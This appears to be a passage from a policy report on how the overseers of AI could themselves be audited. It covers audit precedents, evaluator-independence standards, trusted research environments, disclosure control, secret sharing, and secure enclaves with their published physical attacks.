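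In March 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general reported on an audit of 29 FBI applications for secret surveillance. The FBI could not find the file of supporting documents for four of them. The auditors found apparent errors or unsupported statements in all of the other 25, averaging about 20 per application, with about 65 in the worst. The FBI and the Justice Department had run their own accuracy reviews for years, but they told field offices in advance which applications they would check.

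The auditors compared statements in the applications with the file but did not assess whether the surveillance was justified. When the Justice Department reviewed the same 29 applications, it reported 209 errors to the surveillance court and considered only four of them material. A final audit in 2021 counted more than 400 breaches of the filing procedure in those applications. By then the FBI had also found missing or incomplete files for at least 179 other applications, out of more than 7,000.

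The auditors did not choose the 29 applications at random, so nobody can use them to estimate an error rate for all applications. But the selection method matters less when every file in the sample has problems. Even this small audit prompted the court to demand an explanation and the FBI to search its other files.

### Inspecting accountants, and letting them inspect each other

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board probably runs the largest regular audit of auditors. It inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its staff choose which audits to examine, mostly based on risk, and the firms have no say in the selection.

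In 2024, 39% of the audits inspected by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board had at least one serious deficiency, meaning that the firm had signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The rate was 46% in 2023 and 40% in 2022. For the four largest American firms, it was 20% in 2024. A deficiency doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong, and because inspectors look for risky audits, the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, these auditors are licensed, have detailed standards and decades of practice, and know they may be inspected. AI testers have had much less time to develop standards, so a first audit of their work will probably find problems too.

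Before 2002, the big American accounting firms reviewed one another. Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen, released in January 2002, was favourable. Andersen collapsed within months over its audits of the energy company Enron, and Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms instead.

National audit offices still use peer review, because few people outside the profession could do the job and no higher authority exists. In 2005, a team of foreign audit offices led by Canada's examined the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The team gave it a clean opinion and suggested some improvements. The office under review usually invites its reviewers and agrees the scope with them. The reviewers mainly look at methods and quality control, and they know that they will be reviewed in turn. Unlike Deloitte and Andersen,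 national audit offices don't compete with each other for clients, but a favourable peer review is still weaker evidence than an inspection the subject could not refuse.

### Who can dismiss the auditor

The inspector general who exposed the FBI's errors worked inside the department he was auditing. American inspectors general get their independence mostly from law. Since 2022, a president who wants to remove one has had to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons specific to that person.

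On the evening of 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving the notice or reasons the law requires. Eight of them sued. In September, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

The Justice Department's inspector general kept his job, so embarrassing the government doesn't fully explain whom the president removed. But every inspector general now knows that the law can delay a removal by a month at most. An auditor who knows this may choose safer subjects, and nobody outside would be able to tell.

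The GAO is better protected because the president appoints its head for 15 years but cannot dismiss them. It could audit the Commerce Department's AI centre under its existing powers. It would have more trouble auditing the classified benchmark, which the NSA helps to run, because intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits.

### The White House accord

Most AI proposals from 2025 and 2026 are about auditing developers. They matter here because the same auditors might later examine the overseers, and because they show how far people agree on what an independent auditor is.

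On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee it all. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

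The accord does not define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also leaves open who is qualified to do the work and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and a firm could help design a company's controls and then give a favourable opinion of them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but she is right about the gap. The European Union's AI Office has at least held a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

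According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the six companies agreed in early December to hire their auditors by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies have until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls, so some auditors may start work before the standards they are supposed to check are in place.

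### AEF-1 and its critic

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, has tried to supply the missing definition. Its AEF-1 standard, a set of minimum operating conditions with a checklist, dates from 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside companies, states the core of its position on independence, which is that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment may depend on what the evaluator finds.

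Researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the AEF-1 standard has many gaps. He objects that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator must disclose if a competitor owns part of it, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling it. He also objects that the standard is lenient about family and friends, and that the forum's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator who gave his shares in an AI company to his sister, gets his funding from their father's charity, and receives a job offer from the company halfway through evaluating it.

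An earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), linked the forum's twelve members to overlapping boards, former AI company staff and money from effective altruism. Bak-Coleman has little patience with the movement's fears about AI and is not a neutral judge. Still, the forum could easily address some of his complaints by adding a two-year limit on past employment and a ban on job talks during an evaluation.

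His hardest objection is that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's wish for future access, which METR admitted had affected the drafting of its OpenAI report. No conflict-of-interest form can fix this, because the problem comes from letting the company choose its evaluator.

### A clearinghouse and a licensing bill

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes taking that choice away. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job, so an auditor that gave a developer a bad report would still get its next assignment. This answers Bak-Coleman's objection better than a disclosure rule could.

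The weak point is that participation is voluntary, so a developer that disliked its audits could stop paying. The federation also wants private auditors under government supervision, partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, have made agencies less independent of politics. But a clearinghouse under direct government oversight would face the same political pressure, and it would decide who audits whom.

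The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would make audits compulsory for developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Every six months, each would have to retain a private "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI. The bill is a House of Representatives discussion draft, dated 2 June, by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

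To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would see unredacted records and would have to disclose any limits on its access in its report. The director of CAISI would have to revoke the licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe. The director could also order an extra audit to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is what this report calls an audit of results.

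Other provisions would weaken it. The word "retain" implies that developers would choose their own auditors, as companies do for financial audits. A licensed organisation would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe it failed to foresee, except for wilful misconduct. The reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the public would get periodic summaries, redacted as the director thought necessary. The audit provisions would expire after three years.

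The draft would therefore make CAISI a second secret-keeping overseer, above the private auditors. Neither the licensing section nor the section on CAISI's duties provides for anyone outside CAISI to test how well it checks those auditors, so that would be left to the Commerce Department's inspector general and the GAO. The draft could fix this by adding a clause that requires the GAO to repeat a random sample of CAISI's licensing reviews each year.

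### Where the chain can stop

If every auditor needs an auditor, the layers of audit never end, but in practice each extra layer catches fewer serious errors than the one before. Suppose each layer catches 70% of the serious errors that reach it. One layer leaves 30% of the errors, two leave 9%, and three leave less than 3%.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the layers miss different things. Two auditors who trained at the same agency and read the same files tend to overlook the same errors, so the second might catch almost nothing that the first missed. A planted case or a repeat test by a foreign institute would add more than a third reading of the paperwork.

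The chain of audits can reasonably stop in two places. One is a check that anyone can repeat without special access, such as the random draw. Nobody has to audit the person who ran it, because anyone who repeated it would see a mistake. The other is an institution that voters can remove, or a court that gives public reasons. Accounting in the United States works roughly this way. Firms audit companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms, the SEC oversees the board, and Congress can change or abolish any of it. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the board, but the provision did not survive in the Senate.

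Two layers of auditing could be enough for the example authority. The national audit office, which reports to the legislature, would read all 40 files, retest ten models drawn at random, and run the five planted cases. Every three years, a foreign testing institute would repeat a few of the office's retests and plant a flawed audit file to see whether the office noticed. Both auditors would publish how many errors they had found and how many of their planted cases the staff they audited had missed. Only the voters would oversee the legislature, and they would see those numbers but not the files.

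## Giving researchers controlled access to sensitive records

The national audit office would publish how many mistakes it found in the example authority's work, but it would choose its own questions. An academic might want to study other questions, such as whether small developers wait longer for a decision, or whether models that the authority called safe later cause incidents. The academic would need the authority's records to answer them, and the authority can't publish those records.

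Statistical offices and health services have the same problem with tax returns and medical files. They usually handle it with a trusted research environment, a controlled computer system where approved researchers can analyse sensitive data but cannot take it away.

### The Five Safes

At the start of 2003, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) considered a proposal for a laboratory where academics could analyse confidential records. The proposal came with a framework for thinking about the risks, as Green and Ritchie (2023), in *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework*, recount. It had four parts, and ONS had added "safe data" by 2008:

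- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- Safe people: how far can the data holder trust these researchers?
- Safe settings: how well do the room and the computer system protect the data?
- Safe data: do the records contain more detail than the project needs?
- Safe outputs: could the published results give away something confidential?

Each part is a scale, so the word "safe" is misleading. A data holder can loosen one control if it tightens others. Green and Ritchie illustrate this with three versions of the same dataset. Anyone can download the open version, so all its protection has to come from removing detail. Researchers who sign a licence get somewhat more detail. In a secure facility, staff remove little beyond names and other direct identifiers, because they also review the project, train the researchers, isolate the computers and check every result before it leaves.

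### One request, from application to table

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether pupils who change schools mid-year do worse in exams. She applies to the ONS Secure Research Service.

1. She trains and becomes an accredited researcher.
2. She submits her aims, methods and a list of the data she needs. Staff check that the project is feasible, and a data ethics centre assesses it.
3. The Department for Education, which owns the data, decides whether to agree.
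4. The UK Statistics Authority accredits the project, and an expert panel looks at riskier ones. UK Statistics Authority's *Public Registers* list the accredited projects, the researchers and the data they use.
5. ONS sets up a workspace containing the records without names. She works from an approved location.
6. She asks to take her results out. Staff check them and release what passes.

ONS reports that step 2 to step 4 took an average of 56 working days in the year to September 2026, including time spent waiting for researchers, and that setting up the data took another 33. Together, these stages took about four months before any analysis could begin.

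Her draft table for one town counts the pupils who moved:

| School type | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academy | 46 | 12 | 58 |
| Council-run | 31 | 6 | 37 |
| Total | 77 | 18 | 95 |

The service's default minimum for any count is ten, so the 6 must be removed. Readers could still recover it by subtracting 31 from 37. The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) therefore requires researchers to recalculate the totals from the cells that remain. The council-run total becomes 31, the total for failures 12, and the overall total 89.

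This protects the figure only until someone publishes a second table. If another paper reports that 37 pupils moved to council-run schools in that town, readers can work out the 6 again. Large counts don't prevent this either. Ritchie (2021), in *Ten is the safest number that there's ever been*, gives an example with 32 residents aged 50 to 54 in one table and 31 homeowners in that age group in another. Both numbers pass any ordinary check, but together they show that one of the residents doesn't own a home. To rule this out, a checker would have to know every table anyone will ever produce from the same data.

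### Where the number ten comes from

Ritchie argues that three is the only minimum cell size with a statistical justification. If a cell contains one person, anything published about the cell is about that person. If it contains two, each can subtract their own figure from the total and learn the other's. If it contains three, two of them would have to cooperate to learn the third's.

The ONS laboratory began using a threshold of ten in 2003. Its staff had run simulations, now lost, which suggested that the danger from comparing tables became negligible above five. Ten was well above that, and researchers would tolerate it. Other facilities then copied it, and Ritchie concludes that ten is popular because it is already widely used. Secure facilities in the British public sector use thresholds from three to thirty.

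A higher minimum can also make suppressed figures easier to recover. In the journal version, *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, Ritchie (2022) tried different minimums on real data, including 686 records about charities. When he compared the row totals of two tables, a minimum of three exposed nothing, but a minimum of 13 let him recover a suppressed figure in every row. The higher minimum had suppressed more cells, so there were more that he could work out from the other table.

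ONS sets a default minimum count of ten, but a researcher can ask to release a smaller count if she can show that it is harmless and the data owner agrees.

### Three working systems

ONS had 868 research projects under way in its service in July 2026, 254 of which started in the previous year. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) reports over 6,000 accredited researchers, with about 1,900 active at any time. So controlled access can work for thousands of people, though most of them study the public rather than the office that holds the data.

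OpenSAFELY, developed at Oxford's Bennett Institute, keeps researchers further from the records. They write their code using randomly generated dummy data, then submit it to the platform, which runs it on real patient records inside the data centres of the companies that already store them for family doctors. According to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024), the platform covered 58 million patients' records, and 181 projects had produced 86 peer-reviewed papers.

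Two people check each set of results. Most checks take under half an hour, and researchers usually get an answer within a week, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). Researchers must remove any count of seven or fewer under the rules in OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control*. The platform also recommends rounding the remaining counts. OpenSAFELY's *Updated output checking processes* says checkers had found it increasingly hard to compare each new table with all the overlapping ones from other projects.

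OpenSAFELY's most useful feature for an oversight body is a public log of every run on real patient data. Anyone can see the project, the user, the time and whether the run succeeded, and follow a link to the code. By June 2026, the request numbers in the log had passed 26,000. If a researcher tried a hundred analyses and published only the one that made the data holder look good or bad, a reader could find the other 99.

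For its first years, OpenSAFELY was open only to Covid-19 research. The Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY news* (2026) announced that it began taking applications on other subjects in February 2026. NHS England, which controls the data, decides which projects to approve and charges £25,000 for each.

The third system takes that decision away from the data holder. Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, or what the platforms do about them. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which for many of the biggest platforms is Ireland's. They must disclose their funding, explain how they will protect the data and show that they are independent of commercial interests.

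If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide access. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator makes the final decision.

In late 2026 it was too early to judge this route by published research, because it had opened only on 29 October 2025 and a regulator can take 80 working days to decide on an application before any argument with the platform begins. Article 40 also covers data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers this easier kind of access. Article 40 doesn't apply to the regulators' own files.

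### A house of cards?

*Not fit for Purpose* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts, 2020) calls the Five Safes "fundamentally flawed". It objects mainly that the framework contains no objective standard, so an organisation can declare its data safe without passing any test. It also objects that the framework gives no preference to methods with measurable guarantees, such as cryptography or differential privacy, which adds carefully chosen random noise to results.

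Culnane and colleagues also argue that a strong control can't make up for a weak one. A remote system depends on honest users, since a dishonest user can record the screen. Researchers describe their own projects, so a dishonest researcher can describe a harmless project and carry out another. They compare the framework to a house of cards, in which one failure, especially in judging people, can bring down the other controls. Supporters had compared the five controls to the sliders on a graphic equaliser.

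In 2016 the Australian government published medical billing records, with names removed, for about a tenth of the population. Culnane, Rubinstein and a colleague showed that these were not "safe data" because they could still identify some of the patients.

Green and Ritchie reply that the critics treat "safe" as an absolute standard and then show that nobody can meet it. They agree that the five controls depend on each other, and say designers must therefore consider them together. This dependence is also one reason they refuse to put numbers on the controls, since the value of an IT control depends on how well its users understand it. Another is that any calculated risk of identification rests on guesses about an attacker's motives, time and knowledge. They would rather have decision-makers argue over the evidence than trust a precise figure.

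Although Ritchie helped create the framework, he and Green write that using it does not guarantee good practice, and that an organisation's claim to be "Five Safes compliant" gives the public no meaningful information. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) supports the framework but also finds ambiguities in it.

The defenders seem right that no single score could capture all this. But the lack of a standard is a serious weakness for an oversight body. If the body rejects a critical project as "unsafe", outsiders have no standard for judging whether it was dangerous or merely embarrassing.

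### Leaks and misuse

In April 2026, sellers on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, offered health data from UK Biobank, a research database on 500,000 volunteers. The records didn't include names. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, describes this as data moving beyond approved research into commercial channels, and argues that besides reviewing researchers before they get access, someone has to follow what happens to the data afterwards and hold institutions responsible for it. In November, UK Biobank was preparing to reopen access in phases, with closer vetting of researchers and their institutions, more active monitoring and tougher penalties, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

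Data can also be misused without leaving a secure environment. In 2025, doctors' organisations discovered that researchers had trained an AI model called Foresight on the records of 57 million people inside an NHS England secure environment. They complained that family doctors had supplied the records for research on Covid-19, and NHS England paused the project. The project's supporters said the work concerned the pandemic. Checking the outputs would not have settled the dispute, which was about the purpose of the work. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the campaign group medConfidential complains that Health Data Research UK, the institute it places at the centre of the affair, has faced no consequences.

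### Access to an oversight body's files

An oversight body's secrets differ from medical records in one important way. A researcher who memorises a patient's record can harm that patient. A researcher who memorises one working method of attack could harm a great many people, and no computer system can stop someone from remembering. The example authority should therefore keep researchers away from attack methods unless their project needs them. It could divide its material like this:

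| Material | Who can use it | Setting | Detail | Check on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing procedures and yearly totals | Anyone | Public website | Totals only | Before publication |
| One row per model: score, testing hours, dates, decision | Accredited researchers | Their code runs on the real rows; they see dummy data | Codes in place of names; no test questions | Two checkers from outside the authority |
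| Incident files and transcripts | Researchers with security clearance | Supervised room without phones | Attack steps removed where possible | The same checkers and a security specialist |

The approach in the middle row copies OpenSAFELY, and OpenMined's software similarly lets researchers run approved code on data they can't see. This approach suits most questions about fairness and delay. Incident files are harder because they are mostly text, and a minimum count doesn't help decide whether a paragraph is dangerous.

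The authority would supply the rows, so the input problem applies here too. The environment's operator should check the rows against the documents that the authority committed to in its log.

### When the rule deletes the evidence

A researcher might want to test the claim that the authority favours no developer. Each developer submitted five models, so no count in a table by developer can be higher than five, and a minimum count of ten would remove them all. It would also remove the figure in the authority's own announcement that six models exceeded the danger threshold.

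Lowering the minimum to three would help a little, because the researcher could then report that two developers had three dangerous models each. The rule would still remove the 2 from the table of delayed models, but readers could work it out. The authority has already announced two delays, so if the table shows zeros for seven developers, both delays must belong to the developer whose count is missing. Some environments prevent this by banning zeros as well, as UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* does for linked health studies, but banning them here would leave the table empty.

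Combining developers in pairs gives ten models per cell, which satisfies the rule but protects neither developer, because each can subtract its own five to find the other's results. Two groups of four developers would be safer. A researcher could compare developers that hold government contracts with those that don't, provided she chose the groups before seeing the data. But averaging across four developers could hide a favour to one of them.

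Adding up models over several years is slow. A developer with three dangerous models a year would need four years to reach ten, and by then the officials responsible may have left.

Developers could agree to be named. The Department for Education allows something similar for schools under one of its legal routes. The favoured developer would have little reason to agree, but if the other seven did, readers could work out its figures from the totals. The authority could make consent a condition of testing, but where testing is voluntary this might deter developers from taking part.

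A better remedy is to release the result of a statistical test and keep the table secret. Suppose the authority records how many hours it spent testing each of the 40 models. The average was 40 hours for each of seven developers and ten hours for the eighth, with a typical spread of ten hours among models from the same developer. An F-test, a standard test of whether the eight averages differ, gives a value of 5.6. If the authority treated all developers alike, chance would produce a value that high less than once in a thousand times. The researcher could publish that result without naming any developer.

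The Department for Education's rules would allow a regression, a closely related calculation, if it had more than ten degrees of freedom (roughly, the observations left over after estimating the averages). Here there are 32. But the full regression would also list an estimate for each developer, which would reproduce the forbidden table, so the checkers should release the overall result and withhold the developer estimates.

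The test needs enough models. If the researcher had data on testing hours for only the six dangerous models, and three got 40 hours while the other three got ten, there would be 20 ways to choose which three got the long tests. In two of those, all three long tests go to the same developer, so even the most lopsided pattern would arise by chance one time in ten.

A low probability also doesn't explain why the hours differed. Some models may have had stronger safeguards that took longer to test. The researcher should therefore be able to send the full table to the authority's cleared panel, which could read the files and say publicly whether it agreed with her.

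### Who approves a critical project

In the ONS service and in OpenSAFELY, the organisation that controls the data can refuse a project. That is a poor arrangement for research on the organisation itself, though tolerable for research on a subject like asthma. Green and Ritchie's sample questions for "safe projects" include one about the benefit to the organisations sharing the data, and a study of favouritism might offer the authority none.

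Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, discuss whether a project's purpose should come before the other four controls. If it does, whoever judges the purpose has the most power in the system, so the example authority should not be the judge. A committee appointed by the legislature could decide instead, under rules borrowed from Article 40. The authority would have 15 days to object and would have to suggest an alternative. It could object only because it lacked the data or because access would endanger security, not because it considered the research unhelpful.

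The committee should include some of the authority's critics. OpenSAFELY's oversight group, for example, includes people from medConfidential and the British Medical Association, according to its minutes (OpenSAFELY, 2026). The committee should also publish every application, including those it refuses, with its reasons. If it published only the approved projects, outsiders could not tell if it had turned down every study of favouritism.

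The authority could obstruct a project it disliked in less visible ways. It could spend months preparing the data, so the committee should set deadlines and publish waiting times, as the ONS does. A fee like OpenSAFELY's £25,000 could keep out a critic without a large grant, so the legislature should pay it. An output checker on the authority's staff could cite security to block an embarrassing result, so the checkers should work for the national statistics office.

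The authority can reasonably ask to see a paper before publication. The Department for Education requires ten working days' notice for some research on vulnerable children. Similar notice would give the authority time to point out a factual error or a dangerous detail. If it wanted something removed, the checkers would decide whether to cut it, and any cut would be noted in the published paper.

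## Computing on secrets without pooling them

A trusted research environment still needs one organisation to hold all the records, and sometimes nobody is willing to hand them over. Three agencies might each keep a secret count of serious AI incidents and refuse to show it to the others or to a central office, but be willing to publish the total. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result, such as this total, without showing one another their inputs.

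### Adding up three secret counts

Suppose agency A has recorded 4 incidents, agency B 7 and agency C 2. The simplest method, additive secret sharing, uses arithmetic modulo 100, which here means keeping only the last two digits of any sum.

1. Each agency splits its count into three shares. It picks two at random from 0 to 99 and chooses the third so that all three add up to its count. Agency A might split 4 into 61, 80 and 63, which make 204, or 4 modulo 100.
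2. Each agency keeps one share and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each agency adds up the three shares it now holds and announces the sum.
4. Anyone can add the three announced sums to get the total.

| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's count | 61 | 80 | 63 | 4 |
| Shares of B's count | 35 | 78 | 94 | 7 |
| Shares of C's count | 77 | 38 | 87 | 2 |
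| Announced sum | 73 | 96 | 44 | 13 |

Agency B receives an 80 from A, but A was equally likely to send 80 whatever its count was. Even if B and C compare their shares of A's count, the missing share could be anything from 0 to 99, and so could A's count. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, because a true total of 113 would also come out as 13.

Addition takes little work because each agency does it alone. To multiply two secret numbers, the agencies have to exchange messages, and a large language model does billions of multiplications for every word it produces. This is why secret sharing works well for totals and averages, while the AI tests described below used special hardware instead.

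### What the total gives away

Agencies B and C can't learn A's count from the shares, but once the total is published, they can combine their own counts and subtract them from 13 to get A's count, 4. Better cryptography wouldn't prevent this, because the leak comes from the total, which the agencies agreed to publish. Even B on its own learns that A and C had six incidents between them.

Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, measured this leak for average salaries. What colluders learn depends on the number of "spectators", the participants who are neither colluding nor the target. The figures the colluders enter don't matter, since they can subtract them. With at least five spectators, the calculation removed less than 5% of the colluders' uncertainty about the target's salary. Reducing that to 1% took 24 spectators.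 When two of three agencies collude against the third, there are no spectators.

Repeating the calculation leaks more information, as overlapping tables do. If a fourth agency joins and the other counts stay the same, the change in the total equals its count. Baccarini and colleagues found that when the calculation is run twice, participants are safest if half of them are replaced between runs.

A participant can also lie. If C enters 0 instead of 2, the published total is 11, and only C can correct it. The others are unlikely to notice, because the method hides C's figure from them. This is the input problem again. If each agency committed to its count beforehand, an auditor could later check that count against the agency's files.

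### The Boston wage-gap study

Officials in Boston wanted to measure local pay gaps by sex and race from 2013 onwards. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project stalled. Companies had promised to contribute their payroll figures but feared being sued if they shared them. The organisations that might have looked after the data also feared being sued. Researchers at Boston University offered to calculate the pay gaps without anyone collecting the data.

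According to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*, each company adds huge random numbers to its pay totals for men, women and other groups. In this two-share form of secret sharing, the company sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party adds up the random numbers from all the companies and sends the university only the result, which the university uses to recover the combined pay totals.

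The holders of the two shares could unmask every company's data if they colluded. Himmelsbach and colleagues accept that the university and the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which publishes the study, could do this in theory, but argue that both would risk their reputations and legal liability. The companies are therefore relying on these deterrents as well as on the mathematics.

The study's scale shows that this was enough for many of them. The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* lists 69 companies with 112,600 employees for the 2016 report and 114 companies with 166,000 employees for 2017. By 2021, 134 companies were taking part, with 156,000 employees and $17.4 billion in annual wages. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the gap fell from 21 cents on the dollar in 2023 to 12 cents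 in 2025. Massachusetts has also chosen the university to build a statewide version, under a law that requires employers with at least 100 staff to submit wage data.

The arithmetic was easier than the deployment, which took two years, mainly because the researchers had to win over nervous companies and build a tool that non-technical staff could use with a web browser and a spreadsheet. Companies can submit data at any time during a session of about two weeks, and can correct a mistake by submitting again.

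The council has to settle its questions before a session starts and can't add any until the next one. That is tolerable for a regular survey but would be more of a nuisance in an investigation, where the first answers usually suggest what to ask next. The technique therefore seems best suited to routine statistics. The MIT design for secret court orders, for example, uses it to total figures across courts.

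### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave brings the data back to one place, a protected part of a processor that runs code on data hidden from the machine's owner. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how two organisations that distrust each other can share one:

1. The chip's maker builds secret numbers into each chip during manufacture. The chip derives a private key from them, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can recognise a genuine chip's signature.
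2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys that key when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next one before handing over control.
4. The chip signs a report containing these hashes. This is the attestation. It also contains a random number supplied by the user, which shows that the report is fresh, and a public key created inside the enclave.
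5. Each user checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software they expect. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical file, users can rebuild it themselves or ask someone they trust to do so.
6. If everything matches, each user sends in their data over a channel that only that enclave can decrypt.

The attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that the software is safe. An enclave running a program that sent everyone's data to a stranger would still produce a valid attestation. Somebody has to read the code, and both users have to agree to run it.

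Users also have to trust the chip's maker to keep the chip's built-in secrets and its own signing keys safe, and not to certify a fake chip. The maker also writes the lowest layers of software, which are closed, so outsiders can't rebuild them. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter them to spy on one victim. They say the cloud company and the chip's maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees.

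### The physical attacks

That account was already too optimistic when it was published. In 2025, several research groups showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat its enclaves without help from the chip's maker.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, carried out this kind of attack with less than $1,000 of equipment, using parts available second-hand. Earlier estimates of the cost were around $170,000. The researchers extracted a signing key from an Intel system that passed every official check, which let them sign false attestations. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors while running the work unprotected, and recovered keys from inside an AMD enclave. SecurityWeek reports that two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory, whereas TEE.fail works on the type used with the latest enclaves.

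A fix is unlikely to come soon, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that it is unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix. The weakness comes from the way the chips encrypt memory, and Intel has indicated that it can't repair existing chips with an update. An older Intel design for personal computers resisted this kind of attack, but Intel dropped it partly because it was slow. Both Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as outside what their enclaves are meant to prevent.

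These attacks need direct access to the machine, so an enclave still usefully protects against a distant hacker or a curious administrator. It protects much less against the machine's owner, the main person it was meant to keep out. Chuang and colleagues say users must make sure they trust whoever runs the machine. They describe two precautions some users are adopting, verifying that a chip is in a secure data centre and accepting only particular chips in known places.

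An oversight body and a developer could go further and put the machine in a building that neither controls, such as the national audit office, with staff from both sides present whenever anyone opens the machine. This costs more than renting a server and is less elegant, because it replaces some of the cryptography with physical security.

### OpenMined's two pilots

OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the PySyft software, has been trying for years to make these methods usable between organisations. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two of its pilots.

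The first came out of the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments, online platforms and civil society groups formed after a terrorist attacked two mosques in New Zealand in 2019. Its members wanted to let outside researchers study how recommendation algorithms affect what people see. In 2023 the French video platform Dailymotion loaded a dataset onto a secure server, with details of each video, such as its title and tags, and how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers never saw this data. They wrote their code using mock data, then sent it to Dailymotion with an explanation of what they wanted to find out. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and ran the code.

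The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. This is a real finding about a working system, but the question was milder than whether platforms promote terrorism. According to *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, a case study on the British government's website, LinkedIn also took part, and four outside researchers used the system in all. Each company set a "privacy budget", a cap on how much all the answers together could reveal about individual users.

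This pilot didn't use an enclave. The data stayed with Dailymotion, the company under study, so the researchers had to trust it to load complete and genuine records. Beers and Toner mention that later versions might stop a company from deleting records or swapping one model for another.

The second pilot, in 2024, involved Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, as the AI Security Institute was then called. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to run them on the model. An enclave held the model and the questions. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions, and the institute could not see the model's weights. Nothing could run until both organizations had approved it.

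Neither side's data was secret, however. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released to the public in 2019, and the questions were five rows from a public dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, focuses mostly on whether two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, and people spent all but 71 seconds of that proposing, reading and approving things. The pilot showed that the procedure works, but OpenMined itself says the pilot missed the central milestone of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

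The Gemini pilot of 2026 came much closer. One test used prompts about subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, from a reserve that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, had never shown to any model. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in a local context.

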